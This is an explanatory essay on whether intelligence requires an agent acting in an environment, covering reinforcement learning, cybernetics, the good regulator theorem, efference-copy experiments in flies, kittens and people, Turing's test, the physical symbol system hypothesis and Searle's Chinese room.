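# Does intelligence require an agent acting in an environment?

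## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind all ask whether intelligence requires an agent acting in an environment. An agent is a system that receives observations and produces actions that affect what it observes next. The environment is everything that receives those actions and returns the observations; it may be physical, like a kitchen, or digital, like a folder of files. Functionalists hold that intelligence is information processing, regardless of what carries it out or whether the system ever acts. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that a thinking system must interact with the real world before its symbols can mean anything. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, have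 revived the debate.

Three familiar systems show why the question is hard to answer as it stands.

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches on a heater when the reading falls below a set point. It acts, because the heater changes the next reading. It also has a goal in a minimal sense, because if someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room returns to about the same temperature. The thermostat has no representation of itself, and whether it represents anything else is less clear. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends when it warms, much as smoke accompanies fire, and some philosophers have tried to explain mental content through regularities of this kind. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that such theories have great difficulty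 explaining error. If someone holds a match to the strip and it bends, we can call this a mistake about the room or a correct indication that the strip is hot, and nothing inside the thermostat determines which description is right.

A program that only forecasts the weather receives pressure, wind and humidity readings each morning and outputs the probability of a storm. Its stored pressure value is a good candidate for a representation, since it can be wrong about the actual pressure. But the program does not act, because its output has no effect on the next day's weather. Its developers had the goal of keeping its errors small, but the program cannot steer the weather towards its forecasts. It also doesn't need any state that represents itself. These conclusions depend on where one draws the system's boundary. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*,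 in *Agents Situated in Environments*, allows that an advice-giving program and a human can together be an agent if the human supplies the information and carries out the task. By that standard, the forecasting program and a harbour master who closes the port based on its forecasts are together an agent.

A chess program acts without touching anything. It receives a position, sends a move, and receives the new position after the opponent's reply. Its goal is to win. Its internal record of the board can be wrong, for instance if a fault puts a bishop on the wrong square. To look several moves ahead, it has to roughly predict its own later moves, but it contains no information about the computer it runs on.

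### The loop between agent and environment

The standard picture of acting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In outline:

1. The environment is in some state, *s*, and the agent receives an observation of it.
2. The agent's policy selects an action, *a*. A policy is the rule that maps the agent's history of observations and actions, and its goal if it has one, to its next action.
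3. The environment receives the action and moves to a new state, *s′*.
4. The new state produces the next observation and, in reinforcement learning, a reward.
5. The cycle starts again from *s′*.

The third step is written as a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is *s′* when the present state is *s* and the agent takes action *a*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. If the battery is high and the robot waits, the battery stays high, so P(high | high, wait) = 1. If the robot searches for cans instead, the battery stays high with some probability α and otherwise drops to low. In these terms, a world model is information in a system that can be used to predict the environment's next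 state from the present state and an action. The weather forecaster's output doesn't affect the next state, so P(s′ | s, a) is the same for every output it could print.

In this notation, the state carries everything about the past that matters for the future (the Markov property), but the agent need not see the state. According to *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the state is generally hidden from the agent, which may do better by building its own summary from its history of observations, actions and rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists memory and belief estimation among the remedies. A robot with one forward-facing camera needs such remedies, while a chess program can mostly do without them because it sees the whole board.

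In this framework, the reward expresses the goal. For chess, Sutton and Barto suggest in their chapter a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They warn against rewarding the capture of pieces, since a program might then learn to take pieces even if it loses the game.

Formal definitions of an agent require little. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires only two or more possible actions and a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and it treats an agent and a policy as essentially the same thing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* separates the abstract agent function from the program that implements it, so a lookup table and a neural network with the same outputs share one agent function. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines agent and environment so that swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns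 each definition into the other. The chess program and its opponent are then each part of the other's environment. Even the forecaster meets a definition this loose, since it too maps histories to outputs. But its outputs don't affect its later observations, and the dispute about intelligence is largely about whether they need to.

### Being an agent, having a body, being grounded

Embodiment means having a physical body through which a system senses and acts. It is narrower than being an agent, since the chess program is an agent without a body. The textbooks disagree about whether the body belongs to the agent or the environment. Sutton and Barto's chapter counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Agents and Environments*,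 makes the body part of the agent and calls the part that decides the "controller". The disagreement is harmless as long as readers don't take "the agent acts on its environment" to imply that the agent has a physical body.

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or an inner state to what it stands for in the world. Suppose the forecaster's memory holds the number 985, which came through a cable from a barometer. If the barometer is replaced with a device that happens to send the same numbers at random, the forecaster's calculations run as before, but the number is no longer connected to the air over the town. If grounding requires only a reliable causal link, the original forecaster was grounded without being an agent. Ma and Narayanan also separate grounding from having a body. They require a symbol's value to be consistent and causal and to rest on something outside the symbols, which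 they think a purely digital environment can supply.

Grounding is supposed to explain what philosophers call by an older term, intentionality, which is the property of being about something. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that all mental states have this property and nothing else does. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares it to a bow aimed at a target. The object of a mental state need not exist. A reader can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he never lived, which is one reason a simple causal link to the object cannot fully explain intentionality.

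An intention, unlike intentionality, is a purpose, a state of mind that plays a particular part in bringing about action. The belief that it will rain has intentionality because it is about rain, but it is not an intention. The plan to take an umbrella is an intention and is also about something. The difference can be clearer in machines. A weather-forecasting program may have states that are about storms but no purposes. A thermostat behaves as if it had a purpose, although it may have no states that are about anything.

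### Four meanings of "requires"

Some writers define intelligence in a way that requires acting. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, a survey for engineers, Molina (2026) finds three grounds on which people call a system intelligent: it uses AI methods, it operates as an agent, or it replicates human cognitive abilities. He finds none of the three satisfactory as a general test. Several of the definitions he collects equate intelligence with achieving goals. Under those definitions, the forecaster is not intelligent, however good its forecasts, and no experiment could show otherwise.

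A different claim is that a system can acquire intelligence only by acting. A chess program whose programmers wrote every rule of its play by hand succeeds in its environment, and so meets a definition of the kind just described, but it learned nothing by acting. Conversely, a program that learned chess by playing millions of games against itself and now only annotates other players' games acquired its skill by acting, though it no longer acts.

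"Requires" can also concern meaning. Perhaps a system's inner states are about nothing unless the system has contact with an environment. If sensing counts as contact, the forecaster with its barometer meets this requirement, even though it fails the definition by success and never learned by acting. It fails this requirement too if contact has to include action.

On the remaining reading, the question is what a system that acts must have inside it to act well. The candidates are a world model, a causal model (one that gives what would happen if a variable were set from outside, not only what tends to occur together) and a model of the system itself. A forecaster could meet the requirement for contact and predict storms accurately, but still lack a causal model and so try to prevent storms by holding up the barometer's needle.

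Arguments often combine several of these readings. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four capacities: motivation, prediction, a grasp of causality and learning from experience. They then argue that prediction needs no grounding but the other three do, and that a system can grasp causality only by interacting. Their argument therefore depends on a definition, a claim about acquisition and a claim about meaning. They concede that other definitions could lead to other conclusions, and a reader who drops motivation from the list does remove one of their premises.

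### Seeing a low barometer and making one

A barometer illustrates the difference between predicting well and acting well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this standard example from Richard Jeffrey. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a drop in the barometer and a storm, but the barometer does not affect the weather.

Suppose that pressure is low on 20 per cent of days. On those days the barometer reads low with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.9; on all other days each has probability 0.1. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

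| Pressure | Days | Days with a low reading | Storms on days with a low reading | Storms on all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 180 | 162 | 180 |
| Not low | 800 | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 170 | 260 |

Someone who sees a low barometer reading should expect a storm with probability 170/260, or about 0.65. Finding this probability, written P(storm | low reading), is called conditioning. On days without a low reading, the probability of a storm is about 0.12, so the barometer is useful for predicting storms.

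Now let someone push the needle down by hand every morning. The reading is low on all 1,000 days, and storms still come on 260 of them, because the pressure is what it was. The probability of a storm is 0.26. This is intervening, written P(storm | do(low reading)). An intervention, do(x), sets a variable to the value *x* from outside and cuts the influence of its usual causes. In a diagram with an arrow from pressure to barometer and another from pressure to storm, the hand on the needle removes the first arrow. (That 260 turns up twice in the table is an accident of giving barometer and storm the same probabilities.)

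The probabilities come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). A woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect, which makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. Eating a banana has a value of 1 to her, and a migraine has a value of −20. If she conditions on eating the banana, her expected value is about −12, against −2.4 for leaving it. If she treats eating as an intervention, her expected value is −4.2 for eating the banana and −5.2 for leaving it. Leaving the banana is therefore better by the first calculation and eating it is better by the second, although both use the same data.

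### Three strengths of self-model

Cheryl's case already contains the weakest thing that anyone calls a self-model, which is treating data that the system produced differently from data that it observed. If an agent pushes the barometer's needle down, forgets that it did so and then reads the barometer, it will put the probability of a storm at 0.65 when the right figure is 0.26. A log with two columns can prevent this error. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* describes such a record, with one sequence for the percepts that the controller receives and another for the commands that it issues. The log doesn't need to describe whatever issues the commands.

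A model of one's own policy is stronger, since it lets a system predict what it will do. The chess program has a modest one when it works out how it would answer each reply to the move it is considering. Self-prediction can also interfere with choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is already certain that it will take the five, taking the ten has probability zero, and ordinary conditioning gives its expected value as zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The chess program avoids this problem because it predicts its later moves, not the one it is choosing.

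The strongest form of self-model is a model of oneself as part of the world, an object that the world can affect and one's own actions can change. Demski and Garrabrant explain it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and touches only through the controller. Nothing in the game can reach him, so he can leave himself out of his thinking. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same material, and her own decisions are among the facts she has to reason about. The chess program is in Alexei's position, because no move on the board can damage or rewrite it. A household robot would be in Emmy's position. It would have this kind of self-model if it could work out that a burst pipe in the basement would ruin the computer that runs it, and that it could prevent this by carrying the computer upstairs.

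## Feedback, regulators and self-caused sensation, from 1943

The claim that a machine such as a thermostat can have a goal became a serious scientific proposal during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay, written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

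### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) study an object's input and output and ignore its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They call purposeful behaviour teleological only if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal determines what the object does next.

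A clock is not purposeful in this sense. Someone made it for a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but its hands are not heading for any final position. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, because when the ship turns, its signals change and the torpedo turns too. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for new signals from the frog to correct it, so Rosenblueth and his co-authors class it as purposeful but not teleological.

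A single equation captures the simplest kind of negative feedback. Let *g* be the goal, *x* the object's present position and *k* the strength of the correction:

x(next) = x + k(g − x)

Each step multiplies the error, *g* − *x*, by 1 − *k*. If a torpedo is 10 degrees off course and *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots to 15 degrees on the other side, then 22.5 degrees on the first side, and keeps swinging wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

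They also distinguished predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows a source of stimulation without predicting its path, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what they call second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. So the more demanding kinds of purposeful behaviour already include predicting the results of one's own actions. Plain negative feedback needs signals from an environment, but it doesn't need such predictions or even a weak self-model.

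The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that these definitions let in far too much. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he points out that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would count as "behaving", since it changes with respect to its surroundings. The definition of a goal has a similar weakness. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, and the further it is from the bottom, the harder the slope pushes it back. The 1943 classification can exclude the marble because it has no energy source of its own, but it would be odd if adding one were enough to make the marble purposeful.

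His more lasting objection concerns goals that do not exist. Someone may search a drawer for matches when there are none left in the house. The search is plainly purposeful, but there are no matches to send signals that correct it, and no final condition in which the hand reaches them.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he objected to almost everything in the original essay. They defended their vocabulary by arguing that science has to study people and machines in the same way, so it should describe them in the same terms. Taylor was not persuaded, and explained purpose through an agent's desires and beliefs.

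The appeal to method doesn't solve the problem of the missing matches. A better answer is to put the goal inside the system. If someone sets a thermostat to 30 degrees in a house that the heater can only warm to 22, the heater runs all day because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with a stored setting. But this answer gives up the 1943 method, which ignores what is inside the object. It also makes purpose depend on an inner state that stands for something absent. Negative feedback explains how a system approaches its target, but not what makes the stored setting stand for matches or warmth.

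### The theorem about good regulators

In 1970, the engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a system that controls something well has to contain a model of it. Designers had treated models as optional, but in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that they are necessary. They also concluded that a brain, insofar as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

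Their set-up has a system with states S, a regulator with responses R, and an outcome Z. A function ψ determines the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). They illustrate regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The system includes the movement of the bird and the gun, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Wind, light and the bird's angle of flight are disturbances.

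One could call a regulator good if it keeps the outcome within some set of desirable outcomes. Conant and Ashby describe that standard but use a different one in their proof. For them, regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcome is as low as it can be. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. By this standard, they regard control by error as primitive, because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. A centre in a cow's brain produces heat when the blood cools, but this is only a reserve. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first.

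The proof considers a regulator that knows the system's state and responds with certain probabilities, p(r | s). It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, but in some state *s* it sometimes gives response r₁ and sometimes r₂, and these lead to different outcomes.
2. One of the two outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Change the regulator so that in state *s* it gives the response leading to the commoner outcome more often, and the other response less often.
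3. The probabilities of the outcomes are now more unequal, which means that the entropy is lower. But it was already as low as possible, so the supposition was false.
4. In each state, therefore, all the responses that an optimal regulator ever gives lead to the same outcome.
5. If it still has several responses to choose from in some state, they are interchangeable. Keep one and drop the rest. The regulator that remains is just as good and has no randomness, so its response is a function of the system's state: r = h(s).

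*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) works through a small example with three equally likely system states. The table gives the outcome for each combination of response and state.

| Response | State s₁ | State s₂ | State s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

Suppose the regulator tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in state s₁, and always gives r₂ in s₂ and r₃ in s₃. Outcome z₁ then has probability 5/6 and z₃ has probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gives r₁ in s₁ instead, the outcome is always z₁ and the entropy is zero. In s₂, it could toss a coin between r₂ and r₃ without raising the entropy, since both lead to z₁, but Conant and Ashby would call that coin toss unnecessary complexity.

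The theorem establishes that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, where "simplest" means free of needless randomness. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Thobani adds in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a regulator without noise may not be simpler in practice, because removing the noise can take extra work.

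### How a fixed response counts as a model

The larger difficulty is the word "model". Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But the theorem doesn't limit how much information the mapping may discard, so even a mapping that gives the same response to every state qualifies.

Thobani illustrates this with a golf putter. The system's state is the location of the hole, the response is the angle of the putter, and the ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its angle is a deterministic function of where the hole is, so it is a model of the hole by Conant and Ashby's definition. Yet someone who measured the angle would learn nothing about the hole.

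The definition also fails when the regulator does track the system. The proof gives the regulator the system's state as an input, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system was. Wentworth includes this among his complaints in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), and calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The mathematician John Baez had already struggled to work out what the paper proved, in a 2016 blog post. Low entropy also need not mean good results. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which counts as excellent regulation under the proof's definition.

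Wentworth also worked out when a regulator would need a model. In his version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary and later receives more data, which determine what problem it has to solve. Imagine a coastguard officer who hears a long weather report at dawn and can keep only a short note. Later a call comes in, which might be about towing a yacht, sending a helicopter or closing a beach. Suppose that any difference in the probabilities of the various kinds of weather would change the best response to at least one possible call. Then the shortest note that never leads to a worse decision than the full report would must contain exactly those probabilities, in some code. The officer needs a model because storage is limited and the future task is unknown, whereas the putter has only one, easy task.

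The internal model principle, from control theory, is a stronger relative of the 1970 theorem. In the version Thobani examines, different states of the outside system must correspond to different states of the controller, which rules out the fixed putter. He argues that the spring in a bicycle's suspension still qualifies, because its length varies with the height of the ground under the wheel. He thinks these definitions leave out prediction. A model, in his view, should make predictions that represent something in the target system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial.

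The regulator has no model of itself in any of these results. In the 1970 proof it doesn't need to mark its own actions, because it receives the system's state directly and the outcome is never fed back to it. Animals are in a harder position, because much of what they sense results from their own movements and arrives through the same eyes and skin as everything else.

### The fly with the rotated head

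When a person looks from left to right, the image of the room moves across the eye, but the room appears to stay still. If they close one eye and gently press on the side of the other through the lid, the room appears to jump, even though the eye moves in both cases. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz explained the difference by saying that the brain takes into account the effort of will behind a voluntary eye movement. A finger moves the eye without any command to the eye muscles, so the brain makes no such adjustment.

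Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt turned this idea into a testable mechanism in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950). They called sensory signals that result from an animal's own movement "reafference", and signals with an outside cause "exafference". They proposed that when the nervous system sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, called the efference copy, and uses it to predict the reafference. It then subtracts this prediction from the incoming sensory signals, and whatever remains must be exafference.

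They tested the proposal on a drone fly inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes. When the cylinder rotates to the right, the fly turns right too, a reflex that normally helps it hold its course. When the cylinder stands still and the fly turns on its own, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, but the fly can keep turning. The popular explanation at the time was that the reflex switches off whenever the fly moves on its own.

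Von Holst and Mittelstaedt then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of its body and fixed it there. With the head upside down, the eyes register movement to the left as movement to the right. As expected, the fly now turned left when the cylinder rotated to the right. When it tried to walk in a stationary cylinder, it kept circling in whichever direction it had started. In surroundings without any pattern, it moved normally.

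Some arithmetic shows why. Count movement to the right as positive, and suppose that a normal fly turns 10 degrees to the right. The stripes shift by −10 across its eyes, the efference copy predicts −10, and the difference is zero, so the reflex has nothing to correct. In the fly with the rotated head, the eyes report +10 while the copy still predicts −10. The difference is +20, as if the surroundings were moving to the right, so the reflex turns the fly further to the right. The correction has become positive feedback. The two flies together separate three explanations:

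| Explanation | Normal fly starts to turn | Fly with rotated head starts to turn |
|---|---|---|
| The reflex always runs, without a copy | Reflex pulls it back | Circles |
| The reflex switches off during the fly's own movement | Turns freely | Turns freely |
| The fly subtracts a prediction based on a copy | Turns freely | Circles |
| What von Holst and Mittelstaedt saw | Turns freely | Circles |

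The circling alone would not have been enough evidence for a copy, because a reflex without one would also produce it. In the same year Roger Sperry, who had seen fish circle after he rotated their eyes, independently proposed a similar signal and called it corollary discharge. *Cellular Evidence for Efference Copy in Drosophila Visuomotor Processing* (Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon, 2015) provided more direct evidence from recordings of motion-sensitive cells in fruit flies. When a fly made a rapid turn in flight, these cells received a signal opposite to the visual response that the turn would otherwise cause.

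The fly experiment supports the weakest of the three strengths of self-model, marking one's own actions. The fly's nervous system responds differently to a shift of the stripes depending on whether its own command came first. To do this, it needs a record of the command and a rule for the command's usual effect. It does not need to predict which way the fly will decide to turn, or to represent the fly as one object among others. Whether every system that acts must mark its actions in this way is a separate, formal question.

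### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

The fly's ability might be inborn. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein asked whether an animal has to move by itself to acquire visual control of its movements. They studied ten pairs of kittens, and eight of the pairs lived in darkness until the experiment began. For three hours a day, the two kittens of a pair were at opposite ends of a pivoted beam inside a striped cylinder. One kitten wore a harness and walked. The other rode in a small gondola connected to the walker by a linkage that passed on its movements. Both kittens therefore saw roughly the same changes in the scene, but only the walker produced them.

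Held and Hein tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The walkers stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials. The riders chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. They also did not stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface, or blink at an approaching object. Their pupils responded to light and they could follow a moving object, so their eyes were not at fault. After 48 hours of moving about freely in a lit room, the riders passed the tests of paw placement and depth.

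It is not clear what the riders lacked, although the result is often cited as proof that perception requires action. They may have seen depth well but not learned to use it to guide their legs, which fits their fast recovery. They may have learned to ignore what they saw, because for weeks moving their legs had not changed it. They may also have been bored. Walk, Shepherd and Miller (1988), in *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens*, found that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without walking about if they had interesting moving objects to watch.

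A later experiment from the same laboratory makes general dullness an unlikely explanation. Hein, Held and Gower (1970), in *Development and Segmentation of Visually Controlled Movement by Selective Exposure During Rearing*, let each kitten walk with only one eye open and ride with only the other open. Afterwards, the kittens could guide their movements with the eye they had used for walking, but not with the other. They may still have paid less attention while riding.

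The kitten experiments therefore bear mainly on the claim that a system can only acquire intelligence by acting, and they support it for one ability, using sight to guide movement. They offer less evidence about self-models. If the walking kittens benefited because their own commands predicted what they saw next, then their brains marked those commands, as the fly's does. But Held and Hein did not measure any such signal, and their tests did not require a kitten to predict its own choices or represent itself.

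### Why people cannot tickle themselves

Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith studied the efference copy in people, who can report what they feel. A touch tickles less when people apply it to themselves. In *Central Cancellation of Self-Produced Tickle Sensation* (1998), the researchers scanned volunteers' brains while either the volunteer's right hand or an experimenter moved a piece of soft foam across the volunteer's left palm. In another condition, the volunteer made the same movement but the foam did not touch the palm.

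Brain areas that process touch were more active when the experimenter moved the foam. In the cerebellum, activity was lower when the volunteer's movement produced a touch than when it produced none. The researchers concluded that the cerebellum helps predict the specific sensation a movement will cause, and that the brain uses this prediction to weaken the sensation. This role differs somewhat from the one Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggested in 1943. A brain that predicts the result of a movement can correct the movement without waiting to sense the error.

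The scans could not show how exact the prediction was, or whether the brain simply turns down all touch while the body is moving. To find out, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli*, linked each volunteer's hands through two robots. The volunteer moved the arm of one robot with the left hand, and the second robot moved a piece of foam on the right palm in the same way. The researchers could delay the second robot's movement by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotate its direction by up to 90 degrees.

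Without a delay, people rated the touch as less tickly than the same touch from a robot that moved by itself. The touch felt more tickly as the delay increased, and rotating the movement had a similar effect. A general reduction of touch during movement can't easily explain this, since the left hand was moving in all of these conditions. Knowing that they caused the touch can't easily explain it either, because the volunteers were still driving the robot when the touch came late. The reduction in tickle depends on the touch arriving when and where the brain predicts it.

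The prediction could come from the motor command or from feeling the hand move. Kilteni, Engeler and Ehrsson (2020), in *Efference Copy Is Necessary for the Attenuation of Self-Generated Touch*, compared touches that people produced by moving a finger with touches that occurred when a device moved the finger for them. The touch felt weaker only when people moved the finger voluntarily.

Of the three strengths of self-model, the tickling experiments support the same one as the fly experiment, marking one's own actions, but they require a more precise prediction. The brain has to know something about the body and about how long a movement takes to produce a touch, but it predicts the touch from a command it has already issued. A model of one's own policy would have to predict the command itself, and participants did not have to foresee when they would next move the robot. They also did not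 have to represent themselves as something the robot could injure.

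## Programs without an environment, 1950 to 1991

In these experiments, what the flies and kittens sensed depended on how they moved their bodies. Another line of thought, starting with the mathematician Alan Turing, treats the body as irrelevant to intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game that a machine can play by typing.

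### Turing's test by conversation

In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often if a machine takes the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with storage for around 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes.

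Turing had the players type their answers to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. He did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players can boast about their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask them to demonstrate it. This also excludes some skills that most people would call intelligent, such as tying a bowline, although the interrogator can ask how to tie one.

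Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and so play the game badly, which means that failing proves little. He gave more weight to passing. He compared the game to an oral examination that checks whether a student understands something or has only learnt it by heart. In his example, the examiner asks a poet why a line compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, then objects that Christmas is a winter's day too. The poet answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought few critics would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like this.

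A machine taking Turing's test needs no body, but it is still an agent, because its answers affect what the interrogator asks next. The interrogator is its environment. The test doesn't require a self-model either, although Turing expected machines to have one. He predicted that they would soon help to write their own programs and work out the effects of changes to their own structure.

He also doubted that a machine needs a body to learn. Instead of programming an adult mind, he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. It would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but Turing thought it could still be taught. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but received an education because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But Keller could touch, smell and walk about, and her teacher spelled words into her hand,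 so her education does not show that a pupil can learn without a body.

In his closing paragraphs, Turing suggested that researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which approach was right and recommended trying both.

### Symbols and what they designate

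Researchers mostly began with puzzles, games and other well-structured tasks. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built reasoning programs since the 1950s, stated the assumption behind this work as a hypothesis: "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that stores physical patterns (symbols), combines them into expressions, and creates, changes, copies and destroys those expressions. General-purpose computers closely match this description.

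"Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that a large enough physical symbol system, with the right further organisation, will show general intelligence. Newell and Simon regarded both as empirical claims. For sufficiency, they cited working programs, such as chess programs that had progressed from merely making legal moves to playing serious amateurs. For necessity, they cited programs that modelled how people solve problems, some based on records of people thinking aloud. That evidence is weaker, because a program that matches some human reasoning doesn't show that only a symbol system could produce it. They also noted that the hypothesis had no serious rivals, but this argument would no longer hold if one appeared.

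Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis already includes the environment. They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment. Their account of meaning also refers to behaviour. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The weather-forecasting program's stored pressure value meets the second condition, because the forecast varies with the actual pressure.

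Their working model of designation, however, came from list processing, a programming technique from 1956 in which a symbol holds the memory address of another list, so the machine can find and change that list. The symbol therefore designates another structure of symbols inside the computer. A program could have a symbol for hamburgers that leads to a long list of facts about hamburgers but not to any actual hamburger.

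### The man in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought that such a program would understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story ordered a hamburger, found it burnt and stormed out without paying, the program could infer from its general information about restaurants that he didn't eat it.

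Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses a set of rules in English to choose which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain background information, a story and some questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers because he understands them.

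The first three steps below spell out the thought experiment, and the others follow Searle's own summary of his argument:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone or anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program, whichever program its designers choose.
3. He understands no Chinese.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough by itself for understanding, or for intentionality in general.
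5. Certain processes in the brain are enough for intentionality. (Searle takes this to be an empirical fact.)
6. The brain therefore can't produce intentionality simply by running a program.
7. Anything else that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
8. Nobody can therefore create intentionality by designing programs alone. They would have to duplicate those causal powers.

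This doesn't rule out thinking machines. Searle says that brains are machines that think, and he leaves open whether a different chemistry could do the same. Step 7 requires only that a machine match the brain's powers to produce thought. But Searle doesn't say what those powers are, so an engineer can't check whether a machine has them.

### The systems reply

Some critics reject step 2. They say that the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters together run the program, and that this whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

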